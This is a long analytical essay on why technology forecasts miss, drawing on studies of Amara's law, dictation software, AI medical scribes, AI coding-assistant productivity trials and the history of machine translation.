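People often say that technology forecasts fail in a predictable direction. Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, the think tank behind the 1982 videotex report, held that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If Amara's law, as this is now known, were reliable, anyone could correct a forecast by pushing near dates back and raising long-run estimates.

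Lin defends the law with some cases and argues that early forecasts concentrate on an invention's obvious, direct uses, some of which fail because supporting equipment is missing. Over the following decades, people fix the faults and find indirect uses that nobody had thought of. GPS fits this pattern. In 1977, US government auditors criticised the program because its intended users had not formally established that they needed it. In the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms. GPS is now in nearly every vehicle and delivery system that the US military uses.

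If the law also applied to dates, events forecast for the near future would tend to come late and events forecast for the distant future would tend to come early. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Mullins plotted the errors against the length of the forecast and found no trend, but all of those forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, so they cannot be used to test the short-run half of the law.

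However, this comparison of early and late forecasts leaves out events that had not happened, because they have no timing error to measure. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins analysed, 236 had come true at some point and 187 had not. If the 236 split evenly between early and late, about 118 happened by the forecast date, and around 70 percent of the whole set had not come true on time. This is a rough figure, and Mullins's set includes forecasts about population and economic growth, which can be too low as easily as too high. For technologies, though, an event that has not happened by its forecast date is either late or never coming, so leaving those cases out makes forecasters look more balanced than they were.

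The law is also about effects, while the two studies measured arrival dates. A technology could arrive on schedule and still matter less than people expected in its first years and more than they expected later. No scored collection of forecasts tests this directly. A larger problem is that the law only fits technologies that survive, such as GPS. People overestimated videotex and the rail gun in the short run and, so far, in the long run too. Somebody looking at a disappointing new product cannot use the law to find out whether it is more like GPS or videotex.

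### What lists of famous failures leave out

Most people learn about the history of forecasting from lists of embarrassing predictions, which are useless for estimating how often forecasts fail. If a writer picked the 20 silliest misses from 1,000 forecasts, the list would contain 20 failures whether 900 of the forecasts had been wrong or only 50. The list shows how badly a forecast can miss, but calculating a base rate requires the total number of forecasts, which the writer never counted.

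Selection can also favor forecasts that seem accurate, just as the other lists favor failures. In 2014, newspapers celebrated predictions that Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier and widely called them highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti knew of no study that had scored them.

Lists of failed forecasts also tend to include more that were too high than too low. People remember the flying car that never came, but they usually forget forecasts that were too low, because the product is now everywhere and nobody remembers having doubted it. The famous exception is the mobile phone. By an often-repeated account, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000. There were more than 100 million. If the account is right, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, a far larger error than predicting a million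 electric cars three or four years too soon. Phones at the time were heavy and expensive, and forecasters who assume a product will stay as it is will usually expect few people to buy it.

Solar power is better evidence than a single missed forecast because the same organisation underestimated its growth year after year. Through much of the 2010s, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook showed the amount of solar capacity added each year staying roughly flat. Annual additions actually rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 100 by 2019. The agency says that its scenarios show where existing and announced policies would lead, and that they are not predictions. Governments and investors often read them as predictions anyway, and read that way, they were too low almost every time.

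Funk also found eight technologies that never appeared on the magazine's list, though the market adopted them after 2003 and each had sales above $10 billion in 2015. They included smartphones, at $400 billion, cloud computing, at $175 billion, and tablet computers, at $60 billion. The editors therefore missed twice as many big successes as they found. Their 2005 list included cell-phone viruses, two years before the iPhone came out.

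Funk looked for these eight in the business press in the 2010s, when everyone knew they had succeeded. He did not count the thousands of technologies that the editors passed over and that went nowhere, so the eight do not show how often the editors were right to ignore something. Leaving a product off a list of ten is also different from forecasting a small number for it. The eight do show that a record of only failed bold predictions is incomplete, because it omits the successes that forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the same gap in their own work. They did not count the military technologies that arrived by 2020 without anyone forecasting them, and they call this a profound limitation.

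### Why forecasts lean upward

Lin's study of American military buying gives the fullest account of why people in an organisation would keep forecasting too high. Nobody funds a weapon without an encouraging early result, so the first evidence about any program is nearly always good. People who dislike uncertainty tend to settle on a first impression and then discount later evidence.

A second habit is the planning fallacy, in which people estimate a project's time and cost from its own best case and ignore how similar projects (its reference class) turned out. Lin adds motivated reasoning, in which people accept weaker evidence for a claim they want to be true than for one they want to be false. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, came close to saying this about the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. He wrote that the goal was so desirable that "we can and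 will find solutions" to any problems along the way. The government spent tens of billions of dollars on the program and deployed no defensive weapon from it.

Program managers also have an incentive to exaggerate because they compete for one budget, and a frank report about technical trouble could end a program before it has a chance to prove itself. Researchers call such exaggeration strategic misrepresentation. Lin points out that an outsider usually cannot tell it from sincere hope, and that the effect on the budget is the same. Military culture also encourages optimism. In the Army's Future Combat Systems program, which the government cancelled after spending at least $19 billion, RAND researchers found a belief that managers had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

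This account is persuasive about how optimism arises, but it doesn't measure how common optimism is. Lin chose examples such as missile defence, rail guns and laser weapons partly because officials had made extravagant claims for them, so the cases have the same weakness as a list of famous failures. Kott and Perconti's data provide some independent support. Their worst category, at 0.50, was weapons that hit targets in direct view, which includes lasers and electromagnetic guns. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents succeeded about as often as those from other sources. If the need for funding were the main cause of error, forecasts from the institutions that spend the money would probably have done worse.

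The magazine editors Funk studied had no weapons budget to protect, and he attributes their errors to the people they consulted. They chose the breakthroughs with leading experts, most of them apparently university researchers, and people judge an idea important when they hear about it often. Many of the picks, such as metabolomics and glycomics, are research fields. The products the editors missed were mostly new combinations of improving parts, such as faster chips, cheaper memory and quicker internet connections, and no university department was devoted to them.

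Funk thinks that private companies forecast better because investors punish them for bad choices. His examples are Apple, Amazon and Facebook, which are known for having chosen well, so they cannot settle the question. His point about feedback is stronger. He cites a study of intelligence analysts whose forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in geopolitical outcomes, and he attributes their success to having their work checked. Ten-year technology forecasts are rarely checked. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil began studying rates of technological change because he had noticed that technology companies often build what they planned but fail because they release it at the wrong time. Companies discover this mistake when their money runs short, while a magazine editor or futurist can be just as wrong about the date and publish a new list the next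 year.

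## Dictation: the cost of finding and fixing errors

Kurzweil (1999) predicted that by 2009 people would dictate most of their text, using software far more accurate than human transcriptionists. He knew the technology well and had a dictation product to sell. In 1982 he had founded a company to build a voice-activated word processor, and he dictated part of the 1999 book with its newest product, Voice Xpress Plus, at around a hundred words a minute.

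In the self-assessment that The Kurzweil Library published in 2010, Kurzweil marked this prediction "partially correct", a grade he gave to only 17 of his 147 predictions for 2009. He conceded that most text was not dictated, but he expected dictation to spread and pointed to a dictation app that had become one of the most popular free iPhone downloads in December 2009. The app's popularity shows that many people could dictate and wanted to try it. But the forecast was about dictation's share of all text, which is closer to a measure of intensity of use, and he gave no figure for that share.

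### What speech researchers expected

The people who built speech recognisers were much gloomier. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, bring together five surveys of the researchers at a speech recognition workshop, taken every six years from 1997 to 2021. Each respondent read a list of possible events and gave the year when each would happen, or answered "never". From 2003 the list included Kurzweil's prediction about text. These are the median answers:

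| Survey | Most new PCs have dictation | Software matches an average human transcriber | Most text is dictated | Share answering "never" to most text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2000 | 2020 | not asked | not asked |
| 2003 | 2010 | 2030 | 2100 | 47% |
| 2009 | 2015 | 2035 | never | 56% |
| 2015 | 2016 | 2030 | 2050 | 21% |
| 2021 | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | 5% |

In 2003 the researchers expected most new PCs to have dictation within seven years, but they expected general use to take about a century. They also expected software to match a human transcriber 70 years before people dictated most of their text, so they evidently did not think accuracy alone would make people give up typing.

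The respondents were also too optimistic on the easier questions. The 1997 respondents expected dictation on most new PCs by 2000, and the 2021 respondents put the date at 2020. Over those 24 years, the median date across the twelve statements that appeared in every survey moved from 2010 to 2030. Only 21 researchers answered in 2021, compared with 127 in 2009, so the drop in "never" answers may partly reflect who replied.

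Kurzweil had a dictation product, and in 1999 hardly anyone outside the field could have compared his forecast with researchers' more sceptical views. The 1997 survey results were so negative that the researchers agreed not to publish them, because of the possible effect on funding agencies. *Results from a survey of attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reported them eight years later, together with the 2003 results. The 1997 survey did not ask whether most text would be dictated, but it included a joke version of that idea, in which people lose work days to hoarseness and buy keyboards as an alternative to speaking. Of the 81 respondents, 68 percent said that would never happen.

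### Why 107 words a minute became 25

Dictation was slow because people had to find and fix errors after they spoke. In 1999 Karat and colleagues at IBM tested three commercial dictation programs on people with good typing skills, who copied passages from a novel and composed replies to questions. The fastest users spoke 107 words a minute but ended up with about 25 correct ones, according to a summary by Human Factors International, a usability consultancy. Larson and Mowatt (2003) report in *Speech Error Correction* that people in the IBM study copied 32.5 correct words a minute with a keyboard, compared with 13.6 by dictation at first and 25.1 after weeks of practice.

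At 25 correct words a minute, each word takes 2.4 seconds. Speaking at 107 words a minute accounts for 0.56 seconds of that. The other 1.84 seconds, about three quarters of the total, go on finding and fixing errors. If the software got one word in ten wrong, each error cost about 18 seconds. This gives a simple formula:

time per word = speaking time + error rate × time per error

If the software got only one word in fifty wrong and each error still took 18 seconds to find and fix, a word would take about 0.93 seconds and the user would produce about 65 words a minute. Dictation would match the IBM typists' speed at an error rate of about 7 percent, so a program that got 90 percent of words right was slower than typing, and one that got 95 percent right would have been faster, at about 40 words a minute.

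The formula leaves out proofreading, which takes time even when every word is right. The IBM participants said they usually noticed their own typing mistakes but were much less sure of noticing when the software had misheard them, so they had to keep glancing at the screen or read everything through afterwards. If this takes a quarter of a second a word, roughly a normal reading speed, the user with one error in fifty produces about 51 words a minute instead of 65. Even perfect software would give only 74 words a minute until the user trusted it enough to stop checking. Improving a system therefore directly reduces only part of its checking cost, the time and effort needed to find and fix its errors. The rest falls only when people believe the system has improved.

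Replacing one word took eighteen seconds. It requires at least two steps, selecting the wrong word and supplying the right one, but new users in the IBM study needed 7.3 steps on average and experienced users 3.5. Their favourite method was to say the word again, which worked only 47 percent of the time, and half the time they tried three times before giving up. The software also confused commands with text, so saying "select" might insert that word into the letter. Users made 32 percent of their corrections to repair damage from an earlier correction, so every 100 original errors led to about 147 corrections.

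People also spoke differently when correcting errors. In *Speech and Speech Recognition*, a 2006 experiment, Vertanen had 24 volunteers read sentences to a fake dictation program that showed simulated recognition errors. When they repeated a single word or phrase, they slowed down by 29 percent and over-pronounced it. Vertanen then ran the recordings through three real recognisers, which made more errors on these isolated corrections than on the same words inside a full sentence.

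The quickest way to correct errors was to type. Lewis, also at IBM, found that people who could use a keyboard and mouse made corrections three times faster than people who had only their voice, and got through 63 percent more text. Anyone who bought dictation software to avoid typing would still have needed to type well to get the most from it.

Larson and Mowatt, who worked at Microsoft, tested twelve beginners on three programs, including a later version of Voice Xpress. The participants dictated a paragraph of about 90 words in 53 seconds, or 102 words a minute, about the speed Kurzweil had reported. Correcting it took 544 seconds on average, for a final speed of 10 words a minute. Those who had to select the wrong words by voice needed 17 minutes. The test was harsher than ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose a desktop microphone that caused more errors than a headset.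 Kurzweil admitted that he did not write a hundred words every minute, because he often changed his mind. For a writer who spends most of the time thinking, speaking quickly helps less than these copying tests suggest.

### When dictation became faster than typing

By the mid-2010s the software was much more accurate. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Moore's timeline of the field, records an error rate of 8 percent on conversational speech in May 2015, and Google announcing two years later that its rate had fallen below 5 percent. In August 2016, a Stanford study found that speech recognition had finally outperformed people at typing. That timing fits the 7 percent break-even point surprisingly well, though the tests used different speech and the 18-second figure rests on an assumed error rate.

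People did not switch from typing to dictation. In an earlier paper, *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore, Li and Liao (2016) surveyed the general public and found that they were more optimistic about speech technology than the experts, but that most users still preferred typing to talking. They gave accuracy, privacy and the need for an online connection as the main obstacles. Moore's timeline also lists a 2016 study in which only 3 percent of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in public.

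In November 2015 Microsoft said that voice recognition would replace browser search, as if better recognition were enough. The speech researchers surveyed that year gave 2061 as their median date for speech replacing text-based web search, and 44 percent said it would never happen. The time spent finding and fixing errors explains well why Kurzweil's forecast had failed by 2009, but it explains less well why people still typed in 2016. By then dictating could save users time, but they might still not want to be overheard.

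Dictation has since returned to some offices. Business Report's *The next phase of AI at work?*, which summarises an article in The Wall Street Journal, describes a growing number of tech workers who whisper instructions to AI assistants, and apps that turn rambling voice notes into polished text. Wispr, a startup that makes such software, has reportedly been valued at $700 million. Critics complain that these workers make an office sound like a call center.

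These workers probably lose less time to errors now. A misheard word in a letter to a client has to be fixed, but the speaker can often leave one in a prompt to an AI assistant, which can work out what they meant. If so, dictation is most promising for text that no other person will read. However, a valuation reflects what investors expect, not how much text people dictate. Privacy also remains a problem, which may be why the workers whisper.

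### AI scribes

The best measurements of what the newest speech software saves come from medicine. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor then reviews and edits. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, warns against applying evidence from older dictation systems to scribes, because a scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it. Its draft can omit details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or include invented information. Because the doctor no longer dictates, nearly all the remaining work in the formula above is checking.

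The time savings have been modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on notes than the control group, and those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 percent less, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence intervals for the two products overlap heavily, so the trial does not show that one is better. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and by 18 seconds in the control group.

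Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits. If the entire saving came from those visits, they cut their writing time in them by roughly a third. Doctors probably used the scribe where they expected it to work best, so a gain that large is unlikely to carry over to the other 70 percent. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies came up "occasionally", mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. The harm from errors that a tired doctor misses is separate from the time spent checking, and the section on self-driving cars discusses it.

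A larger study compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five American academic institutions. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that adopters spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, a drop of 10 percent, and saw half a patient more a week. Revenue rose by $167 a month per clinician. Time spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly. According to TechTarget, some advocates had claimed savings of about an hour a day, but primary care clinicians saved about 27 minutes, less than half that.

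Only 32 percent of adopters used the scribe in more than half of their visits. This group saved three times as much documentation time as the others, who might also gain by using it more. But the scribe might instead suit some doctors' visits better, so those doctors use it more. Because the clinicians chose how often to use it, we cannot tell from the study how much each explanation contributes.

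Clinicians who use AI scribes also lose some of the time they save on writing to checking what the scribe wrote. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, documentation fell from 36.3 percent of the visit to 11.2 percent with a scribe. But clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the draft, and visits did not become significantly shorter. One physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* found the tool valuable and planned to keep it, but said it could not produce a final note fit for closing the visit and billing.

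Even so, more than 80 percent of the physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI at work, double the share in 2023. But Becker's *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* reports that only 28 percent used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

Clinicians may value a scribe mostly for how it makes the work feel. In the trial with 238 physicians, both groups with a scribe reported less burnout than the control group, including the DAX users, who saved almost no time. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second randomized trial, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. Scribes reduced exhaustion there too, but did not significantly increase professional fulfillment, according to Consultant360. Reviewing a draft is apparently less tiring than writing from scratch, even when it takes nearly as long.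 If so, the time needed to find and fix errors is a better guide to how much time a tool will save than to how many people will use it.

### Programmers checking AI code

Checking cost works in the same way when an AI system writes a piece of code. Suppose a programmer would need a certain time to do a task alone, and the AI's attempt is good enough some fraction of the time. If the attempt fails, the programmer has to do the task anyway. The AI then saves time on average only if

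time spent prompting, waiting and checking < chance of success × time to do the task alone

With a 44 percent chance of success, a programmer who could do the task alone in 30 minutes saves time on average only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than about 13 minutes. For someone new to that part of the code, who would need three hours, the limit is 79 minutes. This comparison overstates the newcomer's advantage a little, because the newcomer will probably take longer to check the code and may miss more of its faults.

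The early evidence came from a task that took almost no effort to check. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity (2023)*, programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Those with Copilot finished 56 percent faster. But the task had two advantages that are each rare in programming jobs: automatic tests showed immediately whether the server worked, and the assignment resembled many examples in the AI's training data.

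*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the research organisation METR with 16 programmers who had contributed to large, mature open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude models from early 2025.

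The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards estimated that it had saved them 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists who read the design in advance were further off, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and all said they had to modify it. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4 percent waiting for it. Those shares are far smaller than the three quarters of their time that dictation users spent on correction, and too small to explain a 19 percent slowdown by themselves. The rest probably came from writing prompts, idle moments and abandoned attempts. One programmer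 spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and did it by hand.

The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well, as the formula would predict, because someone who can do a job quickly has little time to spare for checking. Some were enthusiastic about using AI on unfamiliar tasks. One who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git said the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but they warn that the study was too small to establish any of them separately.

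For a forecaster, the mistaken estimates may matter more than the slowdown. In a survey, these programmers would have reported that AI saved them a good deal of time, and an adoption forecast based on their answers would have relied on a saving that didn't exist. The forecast might still have been accurate, since 69 percent of the programmers kept using Cursor after the study ended. Some of them found the work less effortful with AI, as doctors do with scribes. Dictation users in 1999 found the work more effortful, because they had to struggle with the software to correct its mistakes.

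The 19 percent figure also went out of date quickly. By August 2025, when METR (2026) began a second study, many open-source programmers had taken up AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves. The new study had 57 participants, ten of them from the first. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18 percent less time (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

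METR thinks the real savings were larger, and its reasons are convincing. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. The study therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI saved the most time. Time had also become harder to measure, because a programmer could start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finished.

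That last change removes most of the waiting from the formula and leaves the checking. It also makes the break-even point easier to reach, because a few failed attempts take little of a programmer's time if they happen in the background. As with dictation, a fairly small improvement in reliability near that point can turn a tool that wastes time into one that saves it. Someone who forecast from the 2025 result that experienced programmers would not benefit from AI for years would probably have been wrong within months.

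## Machine translation: the quality buyers needed and the price of human translators

People who gave up on dictation software could go back to typing, but a reader who knows no Russian has to pay a translator or do without. Buyers therefore weigh a translation program, including the time it takes to correct its mistakes, against a translator's fee. Translators' fees were low in the United States in the 1960s, and a government committee that compared them with machine translation saw no practical case for the machines. By the end of the 1990s, machine translation was nevertheless a mass-market product, used largely for texts that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

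### A demonstration with 250 words

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how it worked. The program had 250 dictionary entries and six rules. An operator who knew no Russian entered, by most accounts, more than sixty sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content," but newspapers preferred the grander examples, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

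Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, forecast that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and said nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

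Each Russian word had at most two English equivalents, and the program chose between them by looking for a code number on a word nearby. The verb *yavlyayetsya* could come out as "appears" or "constitutes". The linguist Paul Garvin gave the name Vladimir the code for "appears" and the noun "understanding" the code for "constitutes". The computer then correctly produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions." But the verb can also mean "is", as in "Vladimir is the director", and there the program would have chosen "appears" again, because the code belonged to the name.

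Hutchins concludes that Garvin wrote the entries for the general sentences specifically for the occasion. The chemistry rules were slightly more general, since they could have handled other sentences of the form "They produce X out of Y". None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a second clause. A perfect score is almost guaranteed when designers fit the rules to the test sentences, and it cannot be used to estimate how often the program would succeed on new sentences.

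The Georgetown group dropped this coding scheme within months. The demonstration still brought in about $400,000 over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million, from the Central Intelligence Agency through the National Science Foundation. Hutchins thinks attracting funds was probably Dostert's more important aim. Like the weapons programs that Lin studied, machine translation got its funding because of an encouraging early result.

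### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time, and that about $3 million was spent on it that year. Many of these researchers thought a working system was close. He thought they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

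Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to that survey, made the case with a children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen. A computer has to identify that meaning too if it is to translate the sentence into a language with different words for playpens and writing pens.

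Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands the subject. The story doesn't give the size of a toy box or a writing pen, but the reader knows that the box does not fit inside the pen.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that somebody could give the computer this knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical" because the computer would need a universal encyclopedia and a way to draw conclusions from it. For example, anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer that it has more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorized either fact.

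He admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers. But a customer who wanted work as good as a qualified translator's would still need a person to check every page, since nobody could tell in advance where the bad sentences would be. He also warned against judging progress by the share of ambiguities that a program had removed. A program that cut the possible versions of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty would have removed nearly all of them, but the remaining eighty would be the hardest to eliminate.

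A few percentage points of accuracy per word make a large difference to whole sentences. If a program gets each word right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole twenty-word sentence right only 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99 percent per word, it gets the whole sentence right 82 percent of the time.

Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no program could have it. Today's language models translate the pen sentence correctly because they have gained a good deal of that knowledge from training on enormous amounts of text. He was also too hopeful about the near future. He proposed that machines draft translations and people correct them, and thought commercial centers working this way had a serious chance of opening soon. Within a few years the US Air Force had such a system, and it cost more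 than most of the alternatives.

### What the committee measured

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded about a decade of machine translation research when they asked for an outside opinion in 1963. The National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) covered quality, speed and cost. Much of its evidence came from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where a computer translated about 100,000 Russian words a day and human post-editors corrected the output.

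The committee cited a test in which people read different English versions of the same Russian papers. In physics, readers of the raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Readers of corrected output were 11 percent slower, and their comprehension was 13 percent lower. In the earth sciences, correction narrowed the comprehension gap only from 25 percent to 23 percent.

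The committee also had seven editors rank ten translations, five from the Air Force and five from the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work out to part-time human translators. The Research Service scored 2,350 points to the Air Force's 1,500. One of the Air Force's five was an unedited human draft, which nearly every editor ranked last and which lowered its total. The other four, all machine translations, averaged 355 points each, against 470 for the Research Service. John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, calculated that even the full difference between the two totals could be due to chance.

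The difference in speed was clearer. The Air Force took 109 days on average to deliver a document, or 44 days for urgent ones, while the Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's bottleneck was the wait for correction, and then for someone to assemble the pages with their figures and equations, rather than the computer.

| Who translated | Cost per 1,000 words | Includes overhead |
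|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | No |
| Air Force computer, with human correction | $36 | No |
| Outside contractors for the Air Force | $33 | Yes |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | Yes |

Correction made up 31 percent of the machine's cost, so output that needed no correction would have cost about $25, still well above the Research Service's $16. This comparison slightly favors the Research Service, which charged by the English word, because an English translation usually runs longer than its Russian original. But even if it ran a third longer, the Research Service's price would come to only about $21 by the Air Force's measure. In 1966, error-free machine translation would therefore still have cost more than the cheapest human translators, unless somebody also found a cheaper way to put the pages together.

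To test whether correction saved time, the committee had 23 translators translate one passage and correct a machine version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks, but the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 to 10.4 when they corrected the machine, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. Fast translators had little to gain from a draft, just as METR's programmers gained least from AI on the code they knew best.

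Human translators were also easy to find. The Research Service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in a typical month. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and not one request for a full-time translator. Some would work for $6 or less per 1,000 words. The country spent about $22 million a year on translation. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanize "a small and already economically depressed industry". The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation."

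### The critics and the money

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the output was poor and that the committee was right to doubt it, but disputes several of the committee's comparisons. The committee printed recent machine translations of an ordinary scientific article beside sentences translated in 1954 and remarked that the older ones read better. They did, because the 1954 program had to translate only sentences that suited it. The committee also put government spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins finds that this sum included computer equipment and other projects, and that machine translation research itself probably got $12 million to $13 million.

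His main objection is that the committee considered only American officials and scientists who needed to read Russian, and ignored companies and governments that had to write in several languages. This objection is sound, though the committee's sponsors had asked about their own needs.

The committee still recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year. But Slocum (1985), in *Machine Translation*, reports that spending on such long-term research also fell. By 1973 the US government was funding three machine translation projects, and by late 1975 it was funding none. The report was not the only cause, since Georgetown's funding had already ended in 1963 and Harvard's project in 1964.

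Government agencies nevertheless kept using machine translation because they had no other quick way to find out what was in a pile of Russian documents. Private companies also kept selling systems built on the technology the committee had dismissed.

### Why rough translation spread first

Slocum divides translation into two uses, finding out what a foreign text says and publishing a text for foreign readers. Readers who only want to know what a text says can often put up with clumsy English, and can order a proper translation if the document turns out to matter. Publishers cannot accept clumsy writing, because a bad manual embarrasses the company that prints it. Each use has its own quality threshold, the lowest quality at which people would choose the machine over what they do now.

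One of ALPAC's calculations helps to explain where the threshold lies. Uncorrected machine output is cheaper to produce than a human translation, but every reader loses time puzzling it out. The machine is the cheaper choice overall when

number of readers × cost of each reader's lost time < human price − machine price

The committee assumed that raw output took twice as long to read, and found that human translation became cheaper once a document had more than about 20 readers. A manual with 10,000 readers has 500 times as many, so at the same prices raw output would make sense only if each reader lost at most one five-hundredth as much time. This calculation leaves out the harm a mistranslated instruction can do, which further raises the quality needed for published text.

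A person reading a foreign web page is at the other extreme, because they would never hire a translator. Without a rough translation they would usually close the page, so almost any output that gives the gist is an improvement. ALPAC came close to noticing this demand. A government program that supplied free translations received requests for five times as many as it could provide, but the committee refused to count them as evidence of need, because it considered demand for almost anything free "insatiable". That was a good reason not to buy more translations at $16 per 1,000 words, but a poor basis for predicting what people would do once translation was free.

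According to *History and Present State of Machine Translation*, early researchers gave almost no serious thought to how people could use imperfect output. Bar-Hillel noted that there were "very many situations" in which less than high quality would do, but he declined to give examples and devoted the rest of his survey to high-quality translation. By 1993 there was a literature on the question. Church and Hovy (1993), in *Good applications for crummy Machine Translation*, suggested that finding a more suitable application for a system might do more for it than improving its output.

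*The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) describes how machine translation spread. The US Air Force installed a system called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976 to cope with its growing paperwork. In the same year, a program called Meteo began translating Canadian weather reports. Meteo succeeded for much the same reason as the 1954 demonstration, because it translated a narrow range of sentences, but Meteo was doing a real job. Large companies began using machine translation for manuals and software during the 1990s, usually with people correcting the drafts. Late in the decade, a free web service called Babelfish brought it to the general public, and Google Translate followed in 2006.

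From around 1990, researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistics drawn from large collections of translated text, and from 2016 Google and others moved to neural networks. Google said in 2016 that its service translated more than 100 billion words a day. At the Research Service's price, the $22 million that Americans spent on translation each year in the mid-1960s would have bought about 1.4 billion words, or about twenty minutes of translation at the rate Google reported.

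Dostert's forecast was about five years late if the test is whether a working system existed, since the Air Force's system became fully operational in February 1964, ten years after the demonstration. If the test is whether ordinary people used the output without editing, he was off by almost forty years. The first mass use, skimming web pages, also differed from the original goal, which ALPAC described as English that a reader could not tell from an American scientist's own writing.

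Machine translation for publication came later still. Slocum saw little or no demand for machine translation of literature, since human translators could easily meet the small need. In November 2025 Amazon began offering self-publishing authors automatic translations of their books, at first between English and Spanish and from German into English. Good modern output also brings back one of Bar-Hillel's worries, that readers get no warning when a smooth translation is wrong in a few places. He preferred clumsy drafts with the doubtful words marked.

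### Translators' work and pay

In 1965 the physicist R. T. Beyer, who translated Russian papers, tried correcting machine output and found that it took at least as long as translating from scratch. He did not yet see the machines as a threat to his job. Professional translators remained hostile to machine translation for decades, but in 2014 Hutchins reported that they had become much less so and were using it to produce drafts. Many now spend much of their working time correcting such drafts.

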